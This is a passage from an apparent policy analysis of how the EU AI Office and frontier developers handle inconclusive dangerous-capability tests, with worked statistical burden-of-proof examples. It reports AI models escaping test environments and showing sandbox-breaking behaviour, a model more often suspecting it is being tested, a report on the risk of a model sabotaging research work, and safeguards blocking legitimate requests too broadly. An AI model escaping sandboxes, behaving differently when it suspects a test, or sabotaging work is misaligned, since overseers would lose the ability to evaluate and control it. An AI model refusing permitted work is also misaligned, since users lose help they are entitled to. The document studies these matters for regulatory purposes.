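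The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, which is less likely because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported the requests on 26 August. Virkkunen later said that the safety questions had gone to about ten companies with the most advanced models, and that the Commission had contacted OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies, among others. The Commission also sent guidance on how outside evaluations should work.

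Mätzler reports that the AI Office also opened a whistleblower channel. This could bring it evidence that no formal request would uncover, such as the warnings OpenAI employees gave their executives before the attack on Hugging Face.

On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their models had escaped test environments, asking how many there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had taken place in Europe (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). Both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but Virkkunen said that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. If a developer has not recorded what its agents did, the Commission cannot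 get those details through a request for information.

In November, the AI Office was still analysing the replies to its first requests. By early December, the Commission did not appear to have announced a formal investigation, an evaluation under Article 92 or a designation under Article 52(4).

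## Treating a model as dangerous when the danger cannot be ruled out

A developer can restrict its own model long before a regulator proves anything about it. Since 2025, several developers have followed their own rule that if tests cannot rule out a dangerous capability, they apply the safeguards meant for it, even without proof that the capability exists. Under this rule, model M's developer would apply the safeguards until further testing brought the upper confidence bound below the trigger.

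### How the companies word the rule

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company release a model with its ordinary protections only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from its danger thresholds. Any other model needed stricter protections, called ASL-3, which included filters that block dangerous questions about chemistry and biology, and stronger defences against theft of the weights. Staff who wanted the lighter protections bore the burden of persuasion and had to show a margin of safety. For the threshold on automated AI research, they could do so with evidence that the model had not reached an easier checkpoint.

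Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, no longer contains that test. The company instead reports "whether we believe we've crossed relevant thresholds", and believing that a model is below a threshold is much easier than showing that it is far below. The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two danger levels, High and Critical. The company has treated models as having reached a level before it had proof that they had, and in August 2026 it said publicly of one model, "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities".

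Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses early warning tests with an "alert threshold", which a model is meant to cross before it reaches the dangerous level of capability. The company can then respond while the model's true ability is still uncertain.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy partly because so many of its test results were inconclusive. According to TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026), the company said the available biology tests could neither rule out a high risk nor prove one, which made the thresholds hard to use as red lines.

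The old policy committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The new one separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. The recommendations would require every frontier developer to make a "strong argument" that its models are safe, but Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic technical training make known weapons. It also promised a public roadmap of safety goals and a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

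The policy still commits Anthropic to delaying very capable models, but only under conditions that depend on its rivals. Anthropic must have either "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk. If Anthropic is unsure about its rivals, neither condition is met, so the commitment does not require a delay.

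Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, defended the change by arguing that if careful companies stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. That is a serious argument about pausing development, but it does not explain why a company should need less evidence before calling its own model safe. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic with announcing the change in advance but thinks it broke promises that other people had relied on. He sees the new version as a plan that rests on trust, because the company can rewrite the policy whenever it likes.

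### Four models that developers treated as dangerous

Anthropic applied the rule to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) describes tests that included trials of how much the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon, questioning by experts, virology tasks, and attempts to evade DNA suppliers' screening. Anthropic could not rule out that the model gave enough help to require ASL-3 protections, so it released the model with them. The less capable Claude Sonnet 4 was released the same day with lighter protections.

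The laboratory trial of novices, which included Claude 4 models, has not settled whether this precaution was necessary, because it could not rule out a doubling of the novices' success rate. Anthropic has since become more confident in its assessments of newer models, and by September 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon.

In July 2025, OpenAI made a similar choice for ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High in biology as a precaution. The laboratory trial is weak evidence about that decision because most participants used other models.

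OpenAI extended the practice to cyber security in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the company's first release to be treated as High in that field, again without definitive proof. Within seven months OpenAI had a model at the level above High, which suggests it was right to prepare early but does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex itself had reached High.

The later model was GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before, from expert assessments and a few days of internal tests, that it could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI tightened security while it continued testing, according to *OpenAI tightens controls*, a news article on US congressman Ted Lieu's website. On 18 August, OpenAI still described its evidence as "preliminary" in *Pacing model development in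 an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI confirmed the Critical classification on 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. A company that waited for proof would have kept weaker controls for those 25 days on a model that turned out to be dangerous.

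The doubt about Astra ended quickly because a cyber test can show the dangerous capability directly. Biology tests rely on harmless substitutes, and the doubt about Claude Opus 4 has lasted more than a year. A precaution that a company calls temporary may therefore be close to permanent in a field like biology.

### Models that Anthropic judged to be below a threshold

Anthropic has resolved doubt differently at CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it can replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need to design and use a new weapon with catastrophic potential.

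Anthropic judged in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 was below the CB-2 threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It judged Claude Opus 5.5 to be below CB-2 in September, and Mythos 5.1 to be below it "with some uncertainty". Under the rule Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4, the doubt about Mythos 5 might have been enough to treat it as above the threshold.

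The definition had also changed about two weeks before the Mythos 5 judgement. The earlier wording concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes to company documents. The new wording requires the model to substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new test looks harder to meet, because a model could give a team a great deal of help without replacing its best scientist. Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 comes close to the old test.

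The evidence for these negative findings is mostly that models failed exercises judged by people. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the published evidence, found that most of Anthropic's case depended on models failing to show strategic judgement, produce expert-level ideas or give well-calibrated technical guidance.

Anthropic has published more detail about a similar exercise with Mythos 5.2, released in November. Mowshowitz quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Participants worked on one scenario involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another involving rare earths.

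- No report from this or earlier exercises had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 8.4.
- Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.
- The model often cited papers of little relevance and overestimated how new its ideas were.

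These results partly support Anthropic's conclusion. CB-2 is about replacing scarce expertise, so poor judgement and low feasibility matter more than the time saved. But the teams also had serious operational problems, some caused by the product and its tools. A well-prepared attacker might avoid these problems, so the exercise may not have drawn out the model's full capability.

The sample is also small. Even if all 32 participants had worked independently and none had produced a feasible plan, the upper confidence bound on their success rate would be about 9%. Nobody has published a limit to compare that figure with. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is probably below CB-2, but asks what score would have led Anthropic to decide otherwise.

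Doubt also grows when a model suspects it is being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected a test. Anthropic accepts that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Anthropic introduced protective measures for novel weapons despite a negative finding, according to *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*. The article proposes formal warning levels below the main thresholds, based on which obstacles to making a weapon a model removes. A company could then respond in stages, and outsiders could see which stage the company thought it had reached.

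### A threshold crossed on expectation

Doubt can also lead to a positive finding, as with Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) admitted that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, as it had promised for all models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

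Under the July version of the policy, a model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. On 5 November, METR published a study of Anthropic's internal data. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speedup to AI.

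An interval from 1.3 to 3 neither establishes nor excludes a doubling, so whichever side had the burden of proof would fail to meet it. METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold.

On 10 November, Anthropic told US financial regulators that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, though it had not observed the necessary ability in current models. The safety document for Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, put that model below the threshold but called the assessment uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the first concerns the company's research as a whole and the second concerns a single model.

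### Costs the company can control

A company that treats a model as dangerous when it is unsure is less likely to clear a dangerous one. If the model turns out to be safe, the company can often limit its losses by filtering only some answers or restricting a feature to approved users while still selling the rest of the product. OpenAI planned to offer Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers before expanding access for defensive work, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

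The size of this cost may explain why Anthropic treated its weapons thresholds differently. If a set of safeguards would prevent 50 units of harm from a dangerous model but cost 1 unit if the model were safe, the cost-ratio formula recommends using them when the probability of danger is above 2%. If the safeguards cost 20 units, the threshold rises to 29%, so a 10% probability would justify the 1-unit safeguards but not the 20-unit ones. Anthropic's recommendations for CB-2 include security strong enough to resist well-resourced attackers, which would cost far more than an answer filter. But Anthropic has not published such a calculation, so outsiders cannot tell whether cost was the reason.

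Users bear part of the burden of these precautions. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could misclassify legitimate work as misuse and slow or stop it, even when the work was unrelated to cyber security. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the widely available version of Mythos 5, passed such a broad range of biology questions to an older model that Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, found the results sometimes comical.

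Companies can correct such mistakes faster than a legislature could. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. Fable 5.2 later produced about 40% fewer biology blocks than its predecessor. Anthropic says the protection is as strong as before, but users can see only the number of blocks, not how many dangerous requests now get through.

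### A rule the company can change

The company that bears these costs also chooses the tests, judges the results and sets the thresholds. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, called for a sixfold buffer between the models it had tested and the danger threshold. The company removed the buffer in October 2024 because the science was too immature to support a precise number. It also disclosed that some of its tests had left out basic elicitation techniques. It revised the threshold for automated research in April and July 2026, and the one for novel weapons in May. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August, just as Astra approached the top level.

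Some revisions are necessary, since a threshold written in 2023 may describe the danger badly. Anthropic also publishes each version with a list of changes, which is how outsiders know about the revisions. But when a company revises a threshold that its models are approaching, it cannot easily show that the models' results did not influence the new wording.

Commercial pressure makes this harder to dismiss. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, and NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) cites legal experts who say shareholders' demands could cloud decisions such as whether to delay a risky model. A trust meant to protect the company's mission can appoint four of the seven directors, but the seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders can together dissolve the trust. In its prospectus, Anthropic gave no assurance that it would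 "correctly identify which capabilities require restriction".

The November announcement about automated research is evidence on the other side, because Anthropic made it nine days before its shares began trading, when a company that wanted only to reassure investors would have had reason to wait. However, the announcement was in a prospectus, where misleading investors carries a much greater risk of legal liability than it does in a voluntary safety policy.

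### What outsiders can check

Outside evaluators now test many of these models before release. The UK's AISI, METR and a group called Frontier Design examined the model behind Mythos 5.2. Such tests can reveal a capability the company missed, but the company still decides whether the model has crossed a threshold.

Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that Anthropic judges to have crossed the threshold for automated research, and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to assess the risk. The company's trust can also request a review. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their disagreements if they protect confidential information. But they get the report at about the same time as the board, and the policy gives them no power to stop a release.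 A model that Anthropic wrongly judged to be below the threshold would not trigger a mandatory review.

METR's November study shows how much outsiders can learn with better access. Its researchers saw test scores for unreleased models and interviewed staff, which let them reach a conclusion about the speed of progress that nobody could have drawn from public data. Anthropic redacted much of the analysis before publication. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could help competitors speed up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a fair reason to keep the details from competitors, but not from a regulator with a duty of confidentiality.

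## The same uncertain case under different rules

A law has to specify in advance what an inconclusive test result means, whereas a company that writes its own safety policy can decide afterwards. For model M, with 100 failures and a trigger of 1%, the outcome depends heavily on the rule. Suppose everyone accepts the assumptions behind the earlier estimate of a 3.5% probability that M is dangerous: a 20% prior, a 2% success rate for dangerous models and a 0.1% rate for safe ones.

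### Four rules and one test record

| Rule | What the decision-maker compares | Result for M |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator must prove that danger is more likely than not | 3.5% probability of danger with 50% | Free of extra duties |
| The law presumes danger from training compute, and the developer must show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 1% | 2.95% upper confidence bound with 1% | On sale, with extra duties |
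| The developer must show the same thing before release | 2.95% upper confidence bound with 1% | Held back until it has 299 clean trials |
| A false clearance counts as 20 times as bad as a false alarm | 3.5% probability of danger with 4.8% | Free of extra duties |

The compute presumption in the table is stricter than the EU AI Act's, which a developer can rebut by showing that its model is well behind the frontier. The presumption applies to M only if M's training compute is above the threshold, as the table assumes. Otherwise, M would be free of restrictions.

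The cost rule clears M by a fairly small margin. If a false alarm is a loss of 1 unit and a false clearance a loss of 20, clearing M has an expected loss of 0.71 units and restricting it 0.96. The first rule also clears M, but its result doesn't depend on these losses. It would still clear M at a 40% probability of danger, even though clearing it would then have an expected loss of 8 units and restricting it only 0.6.

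The two rules that put the burden on the developer give different results partly because they measure proof differently. M has a 96.5% probability of being safe, but its developer cannot show safety with 95% confidence. That probability depends on the prior and the assumed success rates, which the confidence test does not use. If the law required a 95% probability of safety instead of 95% confidence, M would pass under both rules.

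Holding M back for more testing may also cause little loss. At AISI's average price for a cyber run, the missing 199 trials would cost about $2,000. The cost rule in the table compares only permanent clearance with permanent restriction. If the loss from a short hold were a twentieth of the loss from a permanent restriction, and the extra trials would settle the question, holding M would mean a loss of about 0.05 units, compared with 0.71 for clearing it now.

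### When testers do half as well as a skilled user

Now assume that the testers reached only half the success rate a skilled user would. A dangerous model, with which the user succeeds 2% of the time, would succeed in only 1% of the trials. A safe model would succeed in 0.05% of them instead of 0.1%. Among 10,000 models like M, about 732 of the 2,000 dangerous ones would fail every trial (2,000 × 0.99¹⁰⁰), and so would about 7,610 of the 8,000 safe ones (8,000 × 0.9995¹⁰⁰). The probability that M is dangerous becomes

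732 / (732 + 7,610) ≈ 8.8%.

This is above 4.8%, so the cost rule now restricts M. The table repeats the calculation for weaker tests. Its last column applies to both the compute presumption and proof before release.

| Testers' success rate as a share of a skilled user's | Probability that M is dangerous | Regulator must prove danger | Cost rule | Clean trials the developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
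| 100% | 3.5% | Free | Free | 299 |
| 50% | 8.8% | Free | Restricted | 598 |
| 20% | 14.6% | Free | Restricted | 1,497 |
| 0% | 20% | Free | Restricted | No number is enough |

When the regulator must prove danger, poor testing does not change the outcome for M. M's failures on a test cannot raise the probability of danger above its starting point of 20%, so M stays unrestricted even if the test is worthless. The developer can exploit this rule by testing badly and refusing access to anyone who might test better.

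Under the compute presumption and under proof before release, M's position stays the same but its developer needs more trials. The number rises only if the law adjusts it to account for the quality of the testing. If the law accepts any 299 clean trials, the developer can exploit both rules by running weak tests.

The cost rule is the most sensitive of the four, reversing once the testers' success rate falls below about 84% of a skilled user's. It also reverses back quickly, since 69 more clean trials at the same half strength would free M again. But a decision-maker who does not know the testing was weak will still calculate 3.5%.

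Whoever chooses the prior can also exploit the cost rule. With a prior of 10%, M would remain unrestricted even after half-strength testing (4.1%). With a prior of 30%, the regulator could restrict it even after full-strength testing (5.9%).

### Shifting the burden after a modest showing

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), can require one side in a lawsuit over a defective product to prove a little before the other side has to prove the rest. The directive treats software, including AI systems and cloud services, as a product however a company supplies it, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

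An injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The directive makes this easier in several steps:

1. If the claimant has enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court orders the company to disclose the relevant evidence it holds.
2. If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
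3. If the company does disclose it but the claimant still faces "excessive difficulties", for example because the technology is complex, the claimant only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The court then presumes it.
4. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a legal safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

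Article 10, which contains these presumptions, does not define "likely". If it means more likely than not, the third step helps claimants only in countries whose courts normally require stronger proof. Finland and Sweden have made the step easier to reach by leaving out the word "excessive", according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026).

The directive applies to products that companies first put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected in May of that year. Member states had until 9 December to implement it in national law, and many were late. About two months before the deadline, Eversheds Sutherland found that only Hungary and Croatia had finished, while 13 countries, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. Germany published its law on 27 October, and Italy published a decree on 21 November that takes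 effect on 6 December, according to Innovation Post's *Prodotti difettosi, ecco come cambiano le regole sulla responsabilità dei fabbricanti* (2026).

EU directives bind governments, so claimants in the late countries generally cannot use the new presumptions against a company until their legislature adopts them. Even in countries that met the deadline, older products remain under the 1985 rules. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) predicts that the two systems will run side by side for about ten years.

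The directive does not govern whether M's developer may release M, because a claim under it arises only after someone suffers damage. Suppose an attacker used M to shut down a hospital's computers and a patient was injured. The patient could sue M's developer under the directive, but the hospital could not, because only individuals can claim. If M was defective, the attacker's role would not reduce the developer's liability. The patient would still have to establish that M was defective, meaning less safe than people were entitled to expect, and a court could order the developer to disclose its test records.

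A regulator could use similar steps before release. M's 100 failures would not justify demanding the developer's files, but success on an easier version of the task might. The later step, moving the burden of proof to the developer, would need a lower standard than "likely", because M's probability of danger is at most 20% on these assumptions. If the threshold were a 5% probability of danger, the burden would stay with the regulator after full-strength testing, which leaves the probability at 3.5%. It would move after half-strength testing, which leaves it at 8.8%, and M's developer would then need 598 clean trials.

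US patent law can shift the burden of proof when a manufacturing method is secret. A patent holder can often see a rival's product but not how the rival made it. Under section 295 of the Patent Act, the patent holder must show a substantial likelihood that the rival used the patented process, and must have made a reasonable but unsuccessful effort to find out. The rival then has to prove that it used a different process. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026) proposes a similar rule for disputes over whether developers trained AI models on infringing material, because only the developers hold the training records. Requiring a reasonable effort would also suit capability disputes, since a regulator would have to ask for access before shifting the burden.

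Another new EU law, the Platform Work Directive, presumes that people who work through apps such as Uber are employees if the company directs and controls their work. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reports that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had put it into national law by late November, days before the 2 December deadline. Control over someone's work is close to what makes a person an employee, so this basic fact is better evidence of employment than training compute is of a dangerous capability. But control is easier to dispute than compute, and a company could rewrite its contracts to make its control less visible.

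If the first hurdle is low, regulators and claimants can make a thin accusation just to search a company's files. When Germany implemented the Product Liability Directive, the chamber representing its states proposed an explicit ban on such "fishing expeditions". Parliament did not adopt the ban, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), so companies have to argue that a request is unnecessary or disproportionate. If the hurdle is high, the developer can dispute for months whether the regulator has met it while the model stays on sale.

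Moving the burden to developers also works better for some legal limits than for others. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) studies proposals that shift the burden because providers know more about their models than regulators do. It proves that these proposals can work fully as intended only if the set of forbidden behaviours meets certain mathematical conditions. One is that a mixture of two forbidden behaviours must also be forbidden. M's trigger meets this condition, because mixing two models that each succeed at least 1% of the time gives a success rate of at least 1%. A rule against refusing too many or too few requests does not, because mixing a model that refuses too many with one that refuses too few could give an acceptable refusal rate.

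### Weaker proof for lighter duties

Each of the four rules applies one standard of proof to all the extra duties, but a law can set a different standard for each duty. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends that assessors justify the evidence they require by how severe an error would be, who would suffer from it, whether anyone could reverse it and what the alternatives are. A mistaken ban, for example, does far more harm than an unnecessary report.

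The table applies the cost formula to three duties. The cost ratios are invented.

| Duty | Cost of a false alarm compared with the harm the duty would prevent | Applies if the probability of danger is above | M at 3.5% | M at 8.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report test results and incidents | 1 to 99 | 1% | Yes | Yes |
| Limit the risky features to approved users | 1 to 20 | 4.8% | No | Yes |
| Do not release | 1 to 3 | 25% | No | No |

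A mistake about the quality of testing does less damage under graded standards. M's developer would have to report its results in either case, and half-strength testing would add one restriction instead of keeping the whole model off the market. The reports would also give the regulator a chance to notice weak testing.

A regulator could exploit this design by adding expensive demands to the duty that requires the least proof. If "reporting" included a new laboratory trial every month, or if a developer needed the regulator to approve its report before releasing a model, the lightest duty would become a ban at a 1% probability of danger. A legislature can prevent this by listing what each duty includes. Developers could exploit the thresholds between duties by testing just enough to get below the next threshold. M's developer would have good reason to run 69 more half-strength trials, which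 would bring the probability of danger below 4.8%, but no reason to improve the tests.

### When a developer withholds evidence or tests poorly

An adverse inference is a conclusion that a decision-maker draws against a party because that party failed to produce evidence. Its strength depends on how often innocent parties also withhold evidence. Suppose developers of dangerous models refuse access 60% of the time, and developers of safe ones refuse 20% of the time to protect trade secrets. A refusal then triples the odds that a model is dangerous, and the probability that M is dangerous rises from 3.5% to about 9.9%.

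That is enough to restrict M under the cost rule, but far from enough to prove that M is more likely than not dangerous. If a legislature wants a refusal to matter when the regulator bears the burden of proof, it has to give the refusal a fixed legal consequence, as the Product Liability Directive does by presuming a defect.

The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in February 2025, and Italy wrote its own rules partly to prevent a gap in protection, according to Cyber Security 360's *IA, responsabilità penali e civili*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that EU lawmakers are divided over whether to bring liability rules back.

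The Italian decree took effect on 30 September 2026. Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework* explains that a person with a plausible claim for damage caused by an AI system can ask a court to order disclosure of system logs, risk management records and other technical documents. If the opposing party has no good reason for withholding documents that the EU AI Act requires, the court may treat the claimant's allegations as admitted. If the Act was breached, the court presumes that the breach caused the damage, though the defendant can rebut this. Certified compliance with the Act does not by itself protect a company from liability.

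Developers could exploit a narrow version of this design by never creating the evidence. The Product Liability Directive's disclosure rule covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal". In Germany this includes documents a company can compile from information it already has, but the directive's rule doesn't require a company to run a new test. A developer that suspected M was dangerous might therefore be better off not testing it. An AI law could avoid this by providing for the same inference whether a developer hid a test or never ran it.

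A developer could also exploit the ability to rebut the presumption by withholding one damaging test, accepting the presumption, and then rebutting it with several favourable tests. The law could prevent this by barring a developer from relying on its own tests until it had disclosed all of them.

When testing is poor, the regulator could infer a specific shortfall, assuming that testers reached half of a skilled user's success rate unless the developer showed that they did better. The probability that M is dangerous would then start at 8.8%. The developer could lower it to 3.5% by documenting its prompts, tools and computing budgets, and showing that further effort no longer raised scores on similar tasks. This gives the developer a reason to improve its testing methods. But if the assumed rate is too generous, a developer whose tests fell short of it will accept the assumption and say nothing.

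A regulator can exploit adverse inferences by demanding more than a developer can safely hand over, such as unrestricted copies of the weights, and then treating a refusal as a sign of danger. German courts address this problem by appointing an expert to examine sensitive material. A&O Shearman gives source code and training data as examples, and notes that at first only the other side's lawyers see the expert's work. An AI regulator could likewise let an independent evaluator test M on the developer's own computers, giving the developer fewer good reasons to refuse.

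### Clearances that expire

A clearance based on today's tests becomes less reliable as users find better prompts and can afford more computing. Suppose these improvements double a skilled user's success rate with the same model every year. If a developer ran 299 clean trials, using the model as well as a skilled user could at the time, the upper confidence bound on the success rate would be 1%. A year later the corrected bound would be 2%, and the clearance would no longer be justified.

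A law could therefore grant longer clearances to models that pass by a wider margin. With 598 clean trials, the bound starts at 0.5% and reaches the trigger in a year, while with 1,197 it starts at 0.25% and takes two years. Under the cost rule, M's 100 failures would support a clearance of only about three months, because by then users would be far enough ahead of the original testers to push the probability of danger above 4.8%.

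The law also has to state what happens on the expiry date. If the clearance lapses automatically, the developer must produce new evidence to keep it. If it continues until the regulator objects, the expiry date does little more than remind the regulator to review it.

The EU's pesticide law, Regulation 1107/2009, combines the two. It limits the approval of a new active substance to ten years, and the manufacturer has to apply for renewal with updated evidence. But if the authorities are late in deciding on renewal for reasons beyond the manufacturer's control, they must extend the approval. In 2022, the EU extended its approval of the weedkiller glyphosate by a year because the scientific review was unfinished.

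An extension prevents a regulator from removing a model from the market by answering late or not at all, but a developer could exploit it by sending so much material so close to the deadline that the regulator could not finish in time. A fixed filing date, with extensions only for developers that file a complete application on time, would limit both problems.

Developers can also exploit an expiring clearance by publishing the model's weights before it ends, which would make the expiry almost meaningless. A temporary clearance therefore suits only a model that the developer can still withdraw. Permission to publish the weights would need evidence strong enough to allow for years of later improvement. If users' success rates doubled every year for five years, M's developer would need an upper confidence bound of about 0.03% at the start, which takes roughly 9,600 clean trials.
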